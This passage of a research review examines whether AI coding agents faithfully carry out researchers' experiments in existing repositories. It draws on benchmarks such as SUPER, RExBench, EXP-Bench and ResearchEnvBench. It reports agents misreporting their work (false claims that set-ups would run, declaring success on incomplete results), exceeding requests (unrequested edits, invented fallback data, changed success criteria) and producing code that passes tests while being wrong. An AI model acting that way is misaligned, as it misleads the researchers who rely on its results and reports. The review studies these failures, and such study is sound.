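| Added plots or reporting | 23.6% | Usually just clutter |
| Added backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% | Invented data replaces missing data |

These are the worst cases from five models, so the shares don't apply to repairs in general, but they suggest that fallbacks and over-editing often have the same cause. Zhu and colleagues think the models behave as if someone had asked for robust code, when the task was to recover what the original author intended. That habit is risky in research code, which often contains deliberate choices that look like mistakes. For example, the Mission Impossible repository contains ungrammatical English on purpose, and someone tidying it up might well want to correct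 it.

One possible remedy for over-editing is to tell the agent to leave the rest of the code alone. Edwards and colleagues gave agents this instruction and concluded that it is insufficient because the agents still over-edited. They didn't run the agents without it, so their results can't show how much it helped.

When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess editing fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Excess editing is how much more of the function the model changed than the minimal repair did. It fell for all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 points. The instruction seems well worth giving, even though two thirds of the excess remained. Unrequested changes may also be harder to prevent in a repository-level experiment than in a ten-line function, because the agent has many more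 places to make them.

Agents can ignore more specific requests too. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle logging, the messages a program records as it runs, in 4,550 agent pull requests. Explicit instructions about logging were rare, but agents failed to comply with 67% of the constructive requests. This matters because a log message may be the only sign that a program used a fallback.

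An agent that writes all its code from scratch has no old code to over-edit, but it can still do more than the researcher asked. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that an agent with a multi-task experiment plan may add unrequested experiments, change the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results. The paper gives this as a reason for the system's design and doesn't report how often it happens. But it suggests that starting from scratch would replace some deviations with others.

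### A setting changed in one file and restored in another

In the cases so far, the agent wrote the faulty code. Inherited code can also cancel an agent's correct edit. For example, one RExBench task asks for training without early stopping. In a hypothetical version of this task, the repository keeps its settings in one file and starts training from another.

```
# configs/train.yaml
early_stopping: false        # the agent's edit; it was true before

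# run_experiment.sh
python train.py --config configs/train.yaml --early_stopping true
```

The training program reads the settings file, where early stopping is off. It then reads the command line, which takes priority and turns early stopping back on. Training stops early, as it did before, and the program reports an accuracy close to the published one.

The patch is a single correct line, but a line already in the repository cancels it. A reviewer who reads only the patch will not see the cancelling line and will approve the change. Reading the patch is not enough here, even though short patches make inherited code easier to review. A search for suspicious new code would also find nothing, because the agent added no exception handler or default value.

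This is the clearest way the repository itself could hide a deviation, but none of the four RExBench cases took this form. On the real early-stopping task, the OpenHands agent with Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all five attempts without hints.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a close parallel in a working system that runs language model agents. The system's automatic checks were stored in a settings file. For 67 of them, the code was in a field with one name, but the program that ran the checks looked in a field with another. It found nothing there, so it ran an empty program, which can't fail, and recorded a pass. The developers noticed only months later, when they deliberately sabotaged the system to test a new check and the check still passed.

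There is little evidence on how often an agent leaves the wrong setting in force. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 silent security failures in code from agents and found that only 4 (2.4%) were unsafe settings that the agent had received and left unchanged. That category excludes cases like the early-stopping example, where the agent did change the setting. To discover that the change had no effect, the agent would also have had to open the shell script.

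## Whether agents read the code they are given

The argument that existing code keeps agents faithful depends on agents reading files such as the shell script in the early-stopping example and using what they find. The opposing argument depends on agents often failing to do this, and so changing programs they only partly understand.

*SUPER* was the first benchmark to systematically test whether agents can set up and run research repositories. Its results date from 2024, but its analysis of where agents failed still helps in deciding between these assumptions.

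### A test on little-known repositories

The repositories in the main set have a median of 14 GitHub stars, compared with 12,557 for SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified. Little-known repositories tend to have poor documentation, and a model is less likely to remember their code from training, so the agent has to find out how the code works.

The main set has 45 tasks that experts solved from start to finish, with solutions averaging 44 lines of code. An agent's answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.01 of the expert's. This tolerance is strict enough to catch many small departures from the instruction, though some could pass by chance. To save compute, some tasks load only ten examples of a dataset, and an accuracy measured on ten examples can take only 11 values.

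A second set has 152 sub-problems. Bogin and colleagues made each one by masking a step of an expert's solution, such as the code that loads a new dataset, and running in advance the steps that didn't depend on it. The agent had to supply the missing step and reach a stated goal. For a third set, GPT-4o wrote 604 tasks from the README files of other repositories. These have no gold solutions, so an agent succeeds if its assigned script runs for a minimum time without an error.

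The best agent in 2024 used GPT-4o with SWE-Agent, a framework with tools for opening, scrolling through and editing files. It scored 16.3% on the expert tasks and 46.1% on the sub-problems, where it also reached 74.9% of the landmarks (outputs such as "Loading data... 100%").

The averages don't separate two kinds of failure, so the gap of 29 points can't be read as the share of silent deviations. Suppose a sub-problem has three landmarks, for loading the data, training and evaluation. If an agent runs out of time after training, it reaches two of the three and gives no answer, which is a visible failure and wouldn't mislead a researcher. Another agent might train on the wrong data and then evaluate the model, reaching all three landmarks but giving a wrong answer that could mislead a researcher.

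### Better with an error message than without one

Grouping the sub-problems by category shows which kinds of work were hard for the agent. The counts below are the published shares multiplied by 152.

| Missing step | Sub-problems | Average lines in the expert's solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: load a custom dataset or limit its size | 36 | 22.7 | 27% |
| Configuration: set hyper-parameters and other details | 19 | 8.2 | 38% |
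| Goal: run the final script and report its metrics | 38 | 6.5 | 43% |
| Dependencies: install compatible library versions | 30 | 4.1 | 54% |
| Runtime issues: fix an exception or similar fault | 14 | 5.8 | 61% |
| CPU support: make GPU code run on an ordinary processor | 11 | 5.1 | 73% |

Bogin and colleagues conclude that agents do better at resolving a specific error message than at solving open-ended problems. Weighting the last three rows by their counts gives an accuracy of about 60%, compared with 36% for the first three. This gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the sub-problems were independent, but they aren't fully independent because several can come from the same repository.

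Solution length is another possible explanation, since longer code leaves more room for mistakes and the expert needed about 23 lines for data problems, four times as many as for runtime issues. But length explains little of the difference in accuracy between the goal category (43%) and runtime issues (61%), which needed 6.5 and 5.8 lines. An agent fixing an exception can test each attempt by running the program, whereas one reporting metrics may get no sign that it has run the wrong evaluation.

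The link to silent deviation is an inference, because *SUPER* has no count of how many wrong answers in each category came from programs that ran to the end. Installing the wrong library version usually crashes the program, and the agent can then try again, but a wrong setting or dataset rarely stops it. So the agents seem to have been weakest at the steps where a mistake is least likely to cause a crash. These are also the steps where the researcher's instruction tends to differ from what the code already does.

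A check on the scoring of the generated tasks also shows that a script running is a fair sign of progress but a poor sign of a correct result. Bogin and colleagues compared the test "the script ran" with their two stricter measures, using another agent's attempts at the sub-problems. The test agreed with the landmark score in 90% of cases (counting a score above one half as success), but with accuracy in only 69%.

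Most of the disagreements in the remaining 31% were probably scripts that ran but gave a wrong answer or none, since this agent scored 72.5% on landmarks and 41.6% on accuracy. Others could be programs that crashed after printing the right answer, for instance while drawing a figure. Bogin and colleagues suggest that the generated tasks could also be used to train agents. An agent trained on that test would be rewarded for getting the script to run, whether or not the experiment was right. Parris suspects that a similar incentive leads agents to write code that suppresses exceptions.

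### Guessing instead of looking

Bogin and colleagues examined failures on open-ended problems and found that agents commonly didn't go through the repository to understand the relevant code. Agents often invented arguments for scripts and functions instead of looking up how to call them. For example, one agent added `n_examples=10`, an argument that did not exist. Agents also overlooked a setting that a script did accept and tried unsuccessfully to change the value inside the files.

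Whether an invented argument does any harm depends on how the script handles arguments it doesn't recognise. The following script is hypothetical.

```python
# train.py
parser.add_argument("--max_samples", type=int, default=None)
args, unknown = parser.parse_known_args()

# the agent's command
# python train.py --n_examples 10
```

This script reads its arguments with `parse_known_args`, which puts unrecognised ones such as `--n_examples` in a separate list and lets the program continue. `max_samples` therefore keeps its default value, and the program loads the whole dataset and prints an accuracy for the wrong experiment. The only hint might be that the run takes longer than ten examples should. Python's more usual function, `parse_args`, would have stopped the program with an error about `--n_examples`, and the agent would probably then have looked for the right name.

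In both versions, the repository contained the answer one line above the call. Only the first version corrects an agent that guesses. Strict checks in existing code can therefore make a careless agent follow the method, but where the checks are loose, the agent has to read the code to follow it.

Agents also never reconsidered an approach until it failed, according to *SUPER*. A silent deviation doesn't cause a failure, so nothing would prompt such an agent to look again. One experiment gave agents up to three tries and had them reflect on what went wrong, which raised accuracy on the sub-problems from 41.6% to 45.4%. But agents got another try only if they had submitted no answer, so submitting a wrong number never led to a retry.

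Agents may have skipped files partly to save tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. Bogin and colleagues limited each expert task to 600,000 input tokens, and the whole history counts again at every step. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file at step 5 of 30, the framework sends that file 25 times, which uses 125,000 tokens, or about a fifth of the limit. The frameworks shortened long outputs to slow this growth, and Bogin and colleagues don't name token use as a reason for skipping files. Still, a tight limit gives an agent some reason to guess instead of reading, and the same model might read more if the limit were higher.

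### Scores since 2024

The expert tasks are now part of AstaBench, a suite of research tests from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also produced *SUPER*. Ai2 describes them as the hardest of the three sets, with no hints or intermediate landmarks. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores below, with 95% confidence intervals. ReAct is the plain loop of thought, action and output, and Smolagents Coder is another agent framework.

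| Framework | Model | Score on the expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 41.1% ± 12.9 |
| ReAct | GPT-5-mini | 34.6% ± 13.2 |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.6% ± 11.1 |
| ReAct | o3 | 16.3% ± 9.6 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 5.9% ± 6.7 |
| Smolagents Coder | GPT-5 | 3.6% ± 4.8 |

The best score had more than doubled in about a year. But GPT-5 scored 41.1% with ReAct and 3.6% with Smolagents. Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's developers may have tuned it for loops like ReAct, which could make it adapt less well to other ways of working. The Smolagents agent also cost about an eighth as much per task, so it probably did much less work before it stopped.

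Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the top scores for coding and execution had risen substantially by April 2026, with GPT-5.5 in the lead. That category averages the expert tasks with CORE-Bench and a set of short data science problems, so the rise doesn't show how much agents had improved on the expert tasks alone. Ai2 also reports that General Reasoning, a company that builds training environments for AI, has turned the expert tasks into a training environment, so later scores may partly reflect training on the same 45 repositories.

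On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code, installs what it needs, runs the program and answers questions about the output. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent scored above 21% on this level in 2024, but a newer model had reached 78% by the end of 2025. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists that agent, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, at 95.5% after a manual check corrected grading errors. The same model scored no more than 42% in other frameworks.

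These results show that at least some agents can run research code. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the agent is only asked to run the paper's program, not to change it, and most of the difficulties produce error messages. Agents' failures with a repository also depend on the framework, so the habits that Bogin and colleagues saw in 2024 may not be fixed traits of the models.

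### Installed but unable to run

An error message can guide an agent only if the agent runs the code that produces it. The task descriptions in the *SUPER* sub-problems often pointed to the fault, with wording such as "fix the runtime error to complete training". *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left agents to discover the faults themselves.

In each task, an agent received one of 44 machine learning repositories from 2024 or later and a computer with graphics processors (GPUs) but no machine learning libraries. It had to install the repository's dependencies without changing the existing source files. Hidden tests then checked whether the repository's own training or inference program could run. The ranges below cover four agents, running on GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7 and a model based on DeepSeek-V3.1. They exclude repositories to which a test didn't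 apply.

| Hidden test | Share of repositories that passed |
|---|---|
| The machine learning library can use the GPU | 79.5–93.2% |
| The repository's program runs without a GPU | 51.7–58.6% |
| The program runs on one GPU | 41.9–48.8% |
| The program runs on several GPUs | 34.4–37.5% |

The agents usually installed a plausible set of libraries, but fewer than half of the repositories then ran on a GPU. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents installing what such projects usually need without tracing the code that each repository's program runs when it starts.

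The training program in Sapiens, a repository from Meta's research group, needs the computer vision library mmcv. After an ordinary installation, a check that only imports mmcv will succeed. But the program also imports `mmcv.ops`, which works only if it has been compiled for the exact versions of the other libraries. Two agents spent 10 to 12 minutes installing more than 11 gigabytes of software, and both left the program unable to start because `mmcv.ops` was missing. Tracing the program's imports or running it would have revealed the problem.

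Several agents also reported success without checking it. After the set-up, each agent filled in a report on what now worked. Wang and colleagues counted 20 false statements from the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18 from GLM-4.7, 16 from the DeepSeek-based model and 4 from GPT-5.1-Codex. Nearly all were claims that something would run when it wouldn't, often inferred from an installation log that showed no errors. GPT-5.1-Codex made fewer false statements largely because it left uncertain fields blank, and its repositories ran no more often than the others'.

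Strictly speaking, these are not silent deviations, because the researcher who starts the program gets an error at once and the method in the source files is unchanged. But the agents treated a clean log as evidence that the program worked, and an agent that does this could also treat a completed training run as evidence that it had trained the right model. The four models are from 2025, so the pass rates may be out of date.

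### When visible checks pass

The most recent results, from August 2026, come from general scientific software. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 fields, from chemistry to astronomy. The agent sees public tests and a description of a fault or gap. Hidden tests then vary the inputs, for example by changing their scale or order, to check whether the patch corrects the underlying problem.

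Xu and colleagues also sorted the failures by hand into four types. The last two columns below count the two types most relevant to whether agents read the code. In a surface repair, the agent treats the visible symptom without tracing its cause, or explores in the wrong direction. In an incomplete repair, the agent makes a plausible correction to one part of the program but leaves other parts inconsistent with it.

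| Model | Public tests passed | All hidden tests passed | Surface repairs | Incomplete repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 47.9% | 2 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 42.0% | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 40.3% | 13 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 35.3% | 14 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 14.3% | 15 | 33 |

The first and last models did equally well on the public tests, but one solved more than three times as many tasks as the other.

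The public scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each task's public tests were scored pass or fail. If so, Claude Opus 5 passed the public tests on 115 tasks and all the hidden tests on 57, so on at least 58 tasks, or 49%, its patch looked correct but was wrong. This is roughly a rate of silent deviation for a strong current agent, but the hidden tests are designed to expose superficial fixes, so it isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary research work.

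Claude Opus 5 made only two surface repairs, while every other model made at least 12, which suggests that it looked further into the code before settling on a fix. But it left 21 repairs incomplete, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. One task involves a package for analysing magnetic resonance spectroscopy data, which it loads by several routes. A complete repair has to correct the sign of the signal in all of them, so patching one loader would fix the case in front of the agent but leave the others wrong. Cross-file errors also appear in *LMR-BENCH*, where the missing code is a single function.

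These counts depend on judgement, because each failure was put in one category but may have had several causes. An agent might make an incomplete repair because it never opened a relevant file or because it opened the file and misunderstood it.

The agents mostly preserved what already worked. About 95% to 98% of the hidden tests that passed before the patch still passed afterwards, though this average is slightly inflated because a task with no such tests counts as 100%. The agents' larger failing was that they did not fully make the requested change.

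Giving agents more to read didn't reliably help. On 91 of the tasks, Xu and colleagues compared agents with and without additional scientific material, such as the principle behind a calculation or an expert's diagnosis. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 16.5% of the tasks without the material and 23.1% with it, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 36.3% to 31.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the material and twelve only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the explanations sometimes led the agent to settle on a diagnosis too early. A misleading comment in a research repository could have the same effect.

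### Better reading or better repair?

Agents could have improved on the *SUPER* expert tasks just by getting better at fixing errors. The three categories with error messages contain 55 sub-problems, or about 1.2 per expert task, and the 2024 agent solved 60% of them. As a rough estimate, if those steps fail independently of the rest, an agent that never failed them would succeed about 1.8 times as often ((1/0.6)^1.2), which would raise the 2024 score from 16.3% to about 30%.

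GPT-5's 41.1% is higher, but its confidence interval starts at 28%, so better repair could just about account for the difference. Better repair is a harder way to explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 within AstaBench. GPT-4o scored 5.9%, and even the top of its interval, 12.6%, multiplied by 1.8 gives only 23%, which is still below GPT-5's interval. Agents have probably improved at the open-ended steps too.

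That still doesn't prove better reading. Some open-ended steps also produce errors, such as when a data loader looks for a column that doesn't exist, and an agent can get past these by trial and error. Claude Opus 5 made few surface repairs, which is better evidence that a recent agent investigates before it edits, but this comes from one model in one study. File recall in *RExBench* measures whether an agent edited the files that needed changing, which it could do without understanding them.

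A direct test would take little work because the 152 sub-problems and their gold answers already exist. Someone could run a current agent on them and see whether accuracy on data and configuration has risen as much as accuracy on dependencies. They could also check the agent's log to see which files it opened before its first edit and whether it looked up an argument before using it.

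## Whether a missing function is rebuilt from the paper or from the surrounding code

When a function is missing, the paper describes what it should compute, and the surrounding code shows what it receives, what it has to return and how similar functions work. An agent can often write a plausible function from the code alone, and that function may run and even pass tests without following the paper's method.

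Copying from the neighbouring code is a good way for an agent to stay faithful to the method if that code contains enough of it. But code that shows only the interface and general style helps the agent write an incorrect function that still runs. How much of the method the code contains matters most for extensions.

*Beyond the Text* (2026) proposes a way to audit research written by agents. It has a category for such cases, where a module runs but its core steps differ substantially from the written description, and counts them among the problems an auditor can find without running the code.

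### Passing the tests and following the paper

*LMR-BENCH* has 28 tasks from 23 papers on language modelling. For each task, annotators chose an algorithm in the paper, matched it to the code that implements it, and masked that function. Yan and colleagues graded every attempt in three ways. They ran the unit tests, about three per task. A language model compared the new function with the original and classified the attempt as completely correct, right in logic but faulty in implementation, or wrong in logic. Human experts used the same categories and took about ten minutes per function.

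The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks. In the first three rows, the model wrote the function in response to a single prompt.

| Model and set-up | Passed all unit tests | Completely correct (humans) | Right logic, faulty code (humans) | Completely correct (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt | 12 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| o4-mini, prompt | 12 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
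| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenHands | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| o4-mini, OpenHands | 10 | 11 | 6 | 10 |

With a single prompt, GPT-4.1 passed the tests on 12 tasks, but the human graders called only 9 of its functions completely correct. At least three functions therefore passed without being fully faithful in the graders' view. The number could be higher, because the totals don't show whether all 9 approved functions were among the 12 that passed.

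These functions may have used the right method. The graders found the right logic in 17 of GPT-4.1's functions, which could include all 12 that passed, so the faults may lie in details such as how a function handles empty input. Three tests can easily miss such a fault. One task involves TDPO, a training loss with two versions and a setting that switches between them. A function that contains only the default version would pass every test that uses the default.

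The measures also err in the other direction, because graders can approve a function that fails a test. The OpenHands agent with o4-mini passed the tests on 10 tasks, but the graders called 11 of its functions completely correct. Yan and colleagues say that the graders tended to accept unfamiliar but plausible code, even when its output was wrong.

The model judge was stricter than the humans, rating 31 of the 168 functions completely correct, compared with their 52. Yan and colleagues think it put too much weight on similarity to the original code. They report that the judge and the humans agreed 62.5% of the time, but later in the same paragraph they put the figure at more than 70%. The lower figure is exactly 105 of 168, so it probably covers all the graded functions. If the judge and the humans had assigned the categories at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about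 39% of the time.

None of the three measures is reliable enough to determine whether a function follows the paper. The benchmark also can't show whether a correct function came from the paper, the surrounding code or the description of the function, because the agent had all three.

### How often working code is wrong

*EXP-Bench* gives a better idea of how often code runs without being right, because it scores execution and correctness separately. It has 461 tasks from 51 papers, and the agent works in the paper's repository with the scripts for that task removed. A language model checks whether the agent's code contains every required component. Kon and colleagues also ran a subset of the programs in a clean environment.

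Of the 235 programs run for the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 78 (33.2%) worked, but only 35 (14.9%) both worked and were correct. The other 43 working programs, more than half, did not do what the task required. Across all seven combinations of agent and model, 246 programs worked, and 56 of those were correct. Anyone who checked only whether the programs ran would have counted the other 190 (77%) as successes.

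Many of these programs may have been incomplete rather than based on a wrong idea. The most common implementation failure, at 39.7%, was a missing component. In some cases the agent left out Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images to make a model more robust. Training without Mixup still finishes and produces an accuracy figure, so the omission can go unnoticed.

The 77% is probably too high for research work in general. The language model that judged correctness could be wrong, and the agents ran on old models. The agents had only a short summary of the method, and Kon and colleagues treated opening the paper as cheating, so the benchmark can't show whether reading the paper would have prevented these failures.

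ResearchCodeBench tests whether models can write code for new machine learning methods. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey last updated in July 2026, reports that the best model solved 37.3% of the benchmark's 212 tasks. It also reports that 58.6% of errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour. If that share also applied to the best model, about 37% of its attempts would have run but been wrong, roughly as many as were right. The survey doesn't date the score, which may not reflect the strongest models of 2026.

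Agents also produce unfaithful code when they have no existing code to work from. *ReproAgent* (2026), which describes a system for turning papers into repositories, calls "runnable but unfaithful code" a recurring failure. Its examples include replacing a paper's algorithm with a generic training loop and altering a term in the loss. The EXP-Bench figures therefore can't be attributed to inherited code alone.

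### Searching the repository

In *LMR-BENCH*, the agents that searched the repository themselves did worse on the unit tests than the same models answering a single prompt. The difference was 14.3 percentage points (four tasks) for GPT-4o, 10.8 (three tasks) for GPT-4.1 and 7.2 (two tasks) for o4-mini. The comparison doesn't test whether a whole repository confuses agents.

Both the prompted models and the agent worked with existing code. The prompt contained the text of the paper, the file with the missing function and preselected pieces of other files. The agent received a PDF and a folder and had to find everything itself. It also worked inside a framework that could fail for unrelated reasons. In one run, the model's provider rejected the prompt as a possible policy violation, and the function remained empty. The number of functions that human graders judged completely correct hardly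 changed, going from 7 to 6 for GPT-4o, staying at 9 for GPT-4.1 and rising from 10 to 11 for o4-mini. A proper test would keep the framework and the paper the same and vary only how much of the repository the agent could access.

Yan and colleagues attribute 43.1% of the agents' errors to incomplete comprehension of the problem, where the agent grasped the general idea but left out details that the paper only implied, such as when to stop a loop. Another 27.6% came from brittle code, and 13.8% from failing to find or use something in another file. These shares correspond to 25, 16 and 8 out of 58, which is also the number of agent attempts that failed the unit tests. If the analysis covered exactly those attempts, it excludes any function that passed the tests without following the paper.

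An agent makes one kind of cross-file error when it rewrites a helper function that the repository already has. Suppose the existing helper averages a model's scores over the words of an answer and ignores padding, the filler that makes all answers in a batch equally long. The agent doesn't find this helper and writes its own version, which includes each padded position in the average as a zero. For an answer of 10 words with a total score of −20, the correct average is −2. If the answer is padded to 40 positions, the agent's version gives −0.5. The program still runs, but short answers look better than they should.

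In one real example, an agent rebuilt the loss function for SimPO, a method for training a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The repository stores two settings for this loss, one that scales it and one that sets the margin by which the preferred answer should be ahead. The agent used neither. It hard-coded a margin of 1.0, with a comment that this could be a hyper-parameter, and left out the scaling. A researcher who later changed either setting would see no effect on the loss.

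The same function also has a less obvious mistake. SimPO uses an answer's average score, so the agent added an averaging step. But the function receives one score per answer, and the original version does no averaging, so the repository must already have averaged over words before calling it. The agent's step therefore averages over the answers in the batch. The agent followed the paper's description without checking what the surrounding code had already done.

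Another failure suggests that code can also lead an agent away from the paper. DPO, an older method for the same kind of training, uses the following loss for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ(β × h)

Here *h* measures how much more the model being trained favours the preferred answer than a fixed reference model does. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. The OpenHands agent with o4-mini divided by β instead of multiplying by it. If β is 0.1, the agent's loss behaves as though β were 10, which holds the model much closer to the reference. The agent's function still returns numbers in the right format.

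The comment above the function calls β a "temperature parameter", and machine learning code usually divides by a temperature. The agent working on TDPO, which used GPT-4o, saw the same phrase and also divided by β. The comment may have misled both agents, although Yan and colleagues don't offer this explanation and two cases are weak evidence for it. Formulas often came out garbled when the agents extracted text from a PDF, and an agent without a readable formula would have had good reason to rely on the comment.

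### Taking the paper away

To test directly whether agents use the paper, Kim and colleagues withheld it from GPT-4o on AutoExperiment, their masking benchmark. When one function was missing, the agent passed 30 of 85 tasks (35.3%) with the paper and 29 (34.1%) without it.

Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer a missing function's details from other functions, though they had expected the details to come from the paper. The agents also tended to imitate the style of nearby code more than they used the paper's text. Picking out the relevant passages for them didn't help significantly, so finding those passages wasn't the only difficulty.

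This result seems to favour inherited code, since in 29 cases the surrounding code and whatever the model already knew were enough to get the right numbers. But the agent failed 55 tasks even with the paper. Kim and colleagues had chosen papers that correspond closely to their code, so in many of those cases the paper probably contained the information needed, and the agent didn't turn it into a working function.

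The paper mattered more when more functions were missing. Without it, the pass rate fell faster and reached zero with four functions missing. The pass rate for agents with the paper had already dropped to 8.5% with two missing, so the gap at four can't have been large. The trend still fits the idea that the functions in a repository contain hints about one another.

Withholding the code had a much larger effect. In a smaller experiment, agents passed 13.9% of tasks when they couldn't retrieve code from the rest of the repository and 33.3% to 41.7% when they could, depending on the retrieval method. The percentages fit a set of 36 tasks, which would mean agents passed at least seven more with retrieval.

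*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) varied access to the paper and the code in the same experiment. Its 100 tasks come from 36 papers on language processing, and each requires writing one function in an existing repository. Every model received the paper's description of the algorithm and the function's inputs and outputs. Some also had tools for searching the rest of the paper and the work it cites, tools for searching the repository and running code, or both. The table shows how many of the 100 functions passed all their tests.

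| Model | No tools | Paper tools | Code tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 5 | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 26 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 4 | 22 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 4 | 14 | 17 |

The paper tools made no clear difference on their own, and the code tools accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the paper tools to the code tools helped all four models by one to seven tasks, although these gains are too small to be certain for any single model. This would be consistent with agents using the code to get a function working and the paper to correct some of its details.

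The code tools may have helped mainly by preventing crashes. Without them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only 9% of the same-file functions and variables that the original solution relied on, and with them it used 77%. A function that doesn't call the right helpers will often fail visibly. The tools also let the agent run and debug its work, so the jump from 7 to 32 tasks doesn't mean it understood the method better.

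Xiang and colleagues measured understanding separately. They had the models write a comment for each step of the algorithm, then compared these steps and the connections between them with an annotated solution. Models with no tools scored 0.73 out of 1 on average, although almost none of their functions passed. The score rose by only 0.06 when models had both sets of tools. The models could apparently work out roughly what the algorithm should do without seeing the repository. But this measure depends heavily on the comments, which can be correct even when the code is wrong.

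In one run that Kim and colleagues print, an agent used both the paper and the existing code to restore a loss that penalises an image classifier for relying on anything outside the marked object. The agent took the formula from the paper and used an existing function to mark the object's location. The formula also required normalised values, so the agent divided them by the largest one. It commented that this puts the values between 0 and 1, which is wrong if any are negative. Values from −4 to 2, for example, would end up between −2 and 1. The program then crashed because some of the data was on a different processor, and the agent fixed that without returning to the normalisation.

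If an agent restores a masked function's original behaviour, it may not matter whether it used the paper or the surrounding code. The source matters a great deal when the agent is extending the code, because an agent that imitates the surrounding code will tend to write something too similar to it, even if the researcher asks for a loss that differs from the three already in the file. The AutoExperiment result therefore supports using inherited code to fill gaps, but it gives some reason to worry about how agents will implement new methods.

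### Code the model may have seen before

Agents might also succeed without using the paper or the neighbouring code, because the model saw the missing function during training. AutoExperiment's repositories are public, and Kim and colleagues chose papers that other researchers had already replicated, so further versions of the code may be online. The benchmark does not control for memorisation.

The agents probably didn't rely only on memory. Hiding the rest of the code cut their pass rate by more than half, whereas it would have made little difference if they had recalled functions from their names and descriptions alone. This argument isn't conclusive, because the surrounding code could also help the agents recognise the repository and recall the missing function.

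Xiang and colleagues tried to limit recall of the published code by using papers from 2024 and rearranging the code so that each algorithm became a separate function. Without tools, no model solved more than 7 of the 100 tasks, so models seem to have rarely recalled the code from a description alone. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in 2025, and its training data could have included some of the repositories. The code tools also included web search, so an agent could have found the published solution unless something blocked access to it.

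A model can also get a well-known method wrong. DPO is one of the most widely used ways to train a language model on preferences, and many public repositories contain its loss, but the agent with o4-mini still divided by β.

If a model has memorized the original function, restoring it is faithful to the experiment, but the score will overstate how well the agent would handle an unpublished method. This is a good reason for *RExBench* to keep its solutions private. A model may also have memorized a more popular version of the method than the one in the paper. Suppose a research group modifies DPO to account for answer length, and an agent has to restore the modified loss. If the agent writes the ordinary DPO loss, it will fit the rest of the program and training will go well, because ordinary DPO works. The reported accuracy will be for ordinary DPO, but the researcher will believe it came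 from the modified version.

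## Whether stronger agents fail more silently

An agent needs some competence to write the ordinary DPO loss instead of a modified one. A weaker agent might have left the function empty, and the researcher would have noticed at once. Edwards and colleagues think this pattern is general. They found that better models produced more silent deviations on *RExBench*, with 6 for the OpenHands agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for the same agent using Claude 4 Sonnet. If they are right, the case that inherited code hides deviations gets stronger as models improve.

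### How RExBench decides that a run is correct

Edwards and colleagues released *RExBench* in 2025, revised it in April 2026 and published it that July at ACL, a large conference on language processing. They included only extensions whose gold solutions finished within 12 hours on one GPU. They keep these solutions in private repositories outside GitHub, because developers have trained models on GitHub's contents.

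The agent receives the paper, the repository and the instruction, and submits a patch. Edwards and colleagues apply the patch and run the experiment on the same type of machine they used for the gold solution. Each agent makes five attempts at each of the twelve tasks, 60 in all. The agents cannot run Python, so they never test their experiments. An agent in ordinary use would notice many of the crashes and try to fix them.

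Besides execution success and final success, the benchmark measures file recall, the share of the files changed in the gold solution that the agent also changed. File recall is a weak guide to success. The aider agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a file recall of 81% but got the right result in 8% of attempts. On the Instruction Tuning task, the OpenHands agent with Claude 4 Sonnet changed none of the expected files but got the right result in two of its five attempts.

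If an experiment always gives the same output, the agent's result must match the gold result exactly. Otherwise, Edwards and colleagues run the gold solution five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They accept any result within two standard deviations of the mean. For example, if the five gold runs score 70.1, 70.4, 70.6, 70.9 and 71.0, the mean is 70.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the agent passes with a score between about 69.9 and 71.3.

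Roughly one correct result in seven should fall outside the accepted range of two standard deviations. The failure rate would be about 5% if the true mean and standard deviation were known, but five runs give only rough estimates of both. If correct results follow a normal distribution, the gap between a new result and the estimated mean, divided by the estimated standard deviation times √(1 + 1/5), follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. At the edge of the accepted range, this ratio is 2/√1.2, or 1.83, and about 14% of the distribution lies further from zero.

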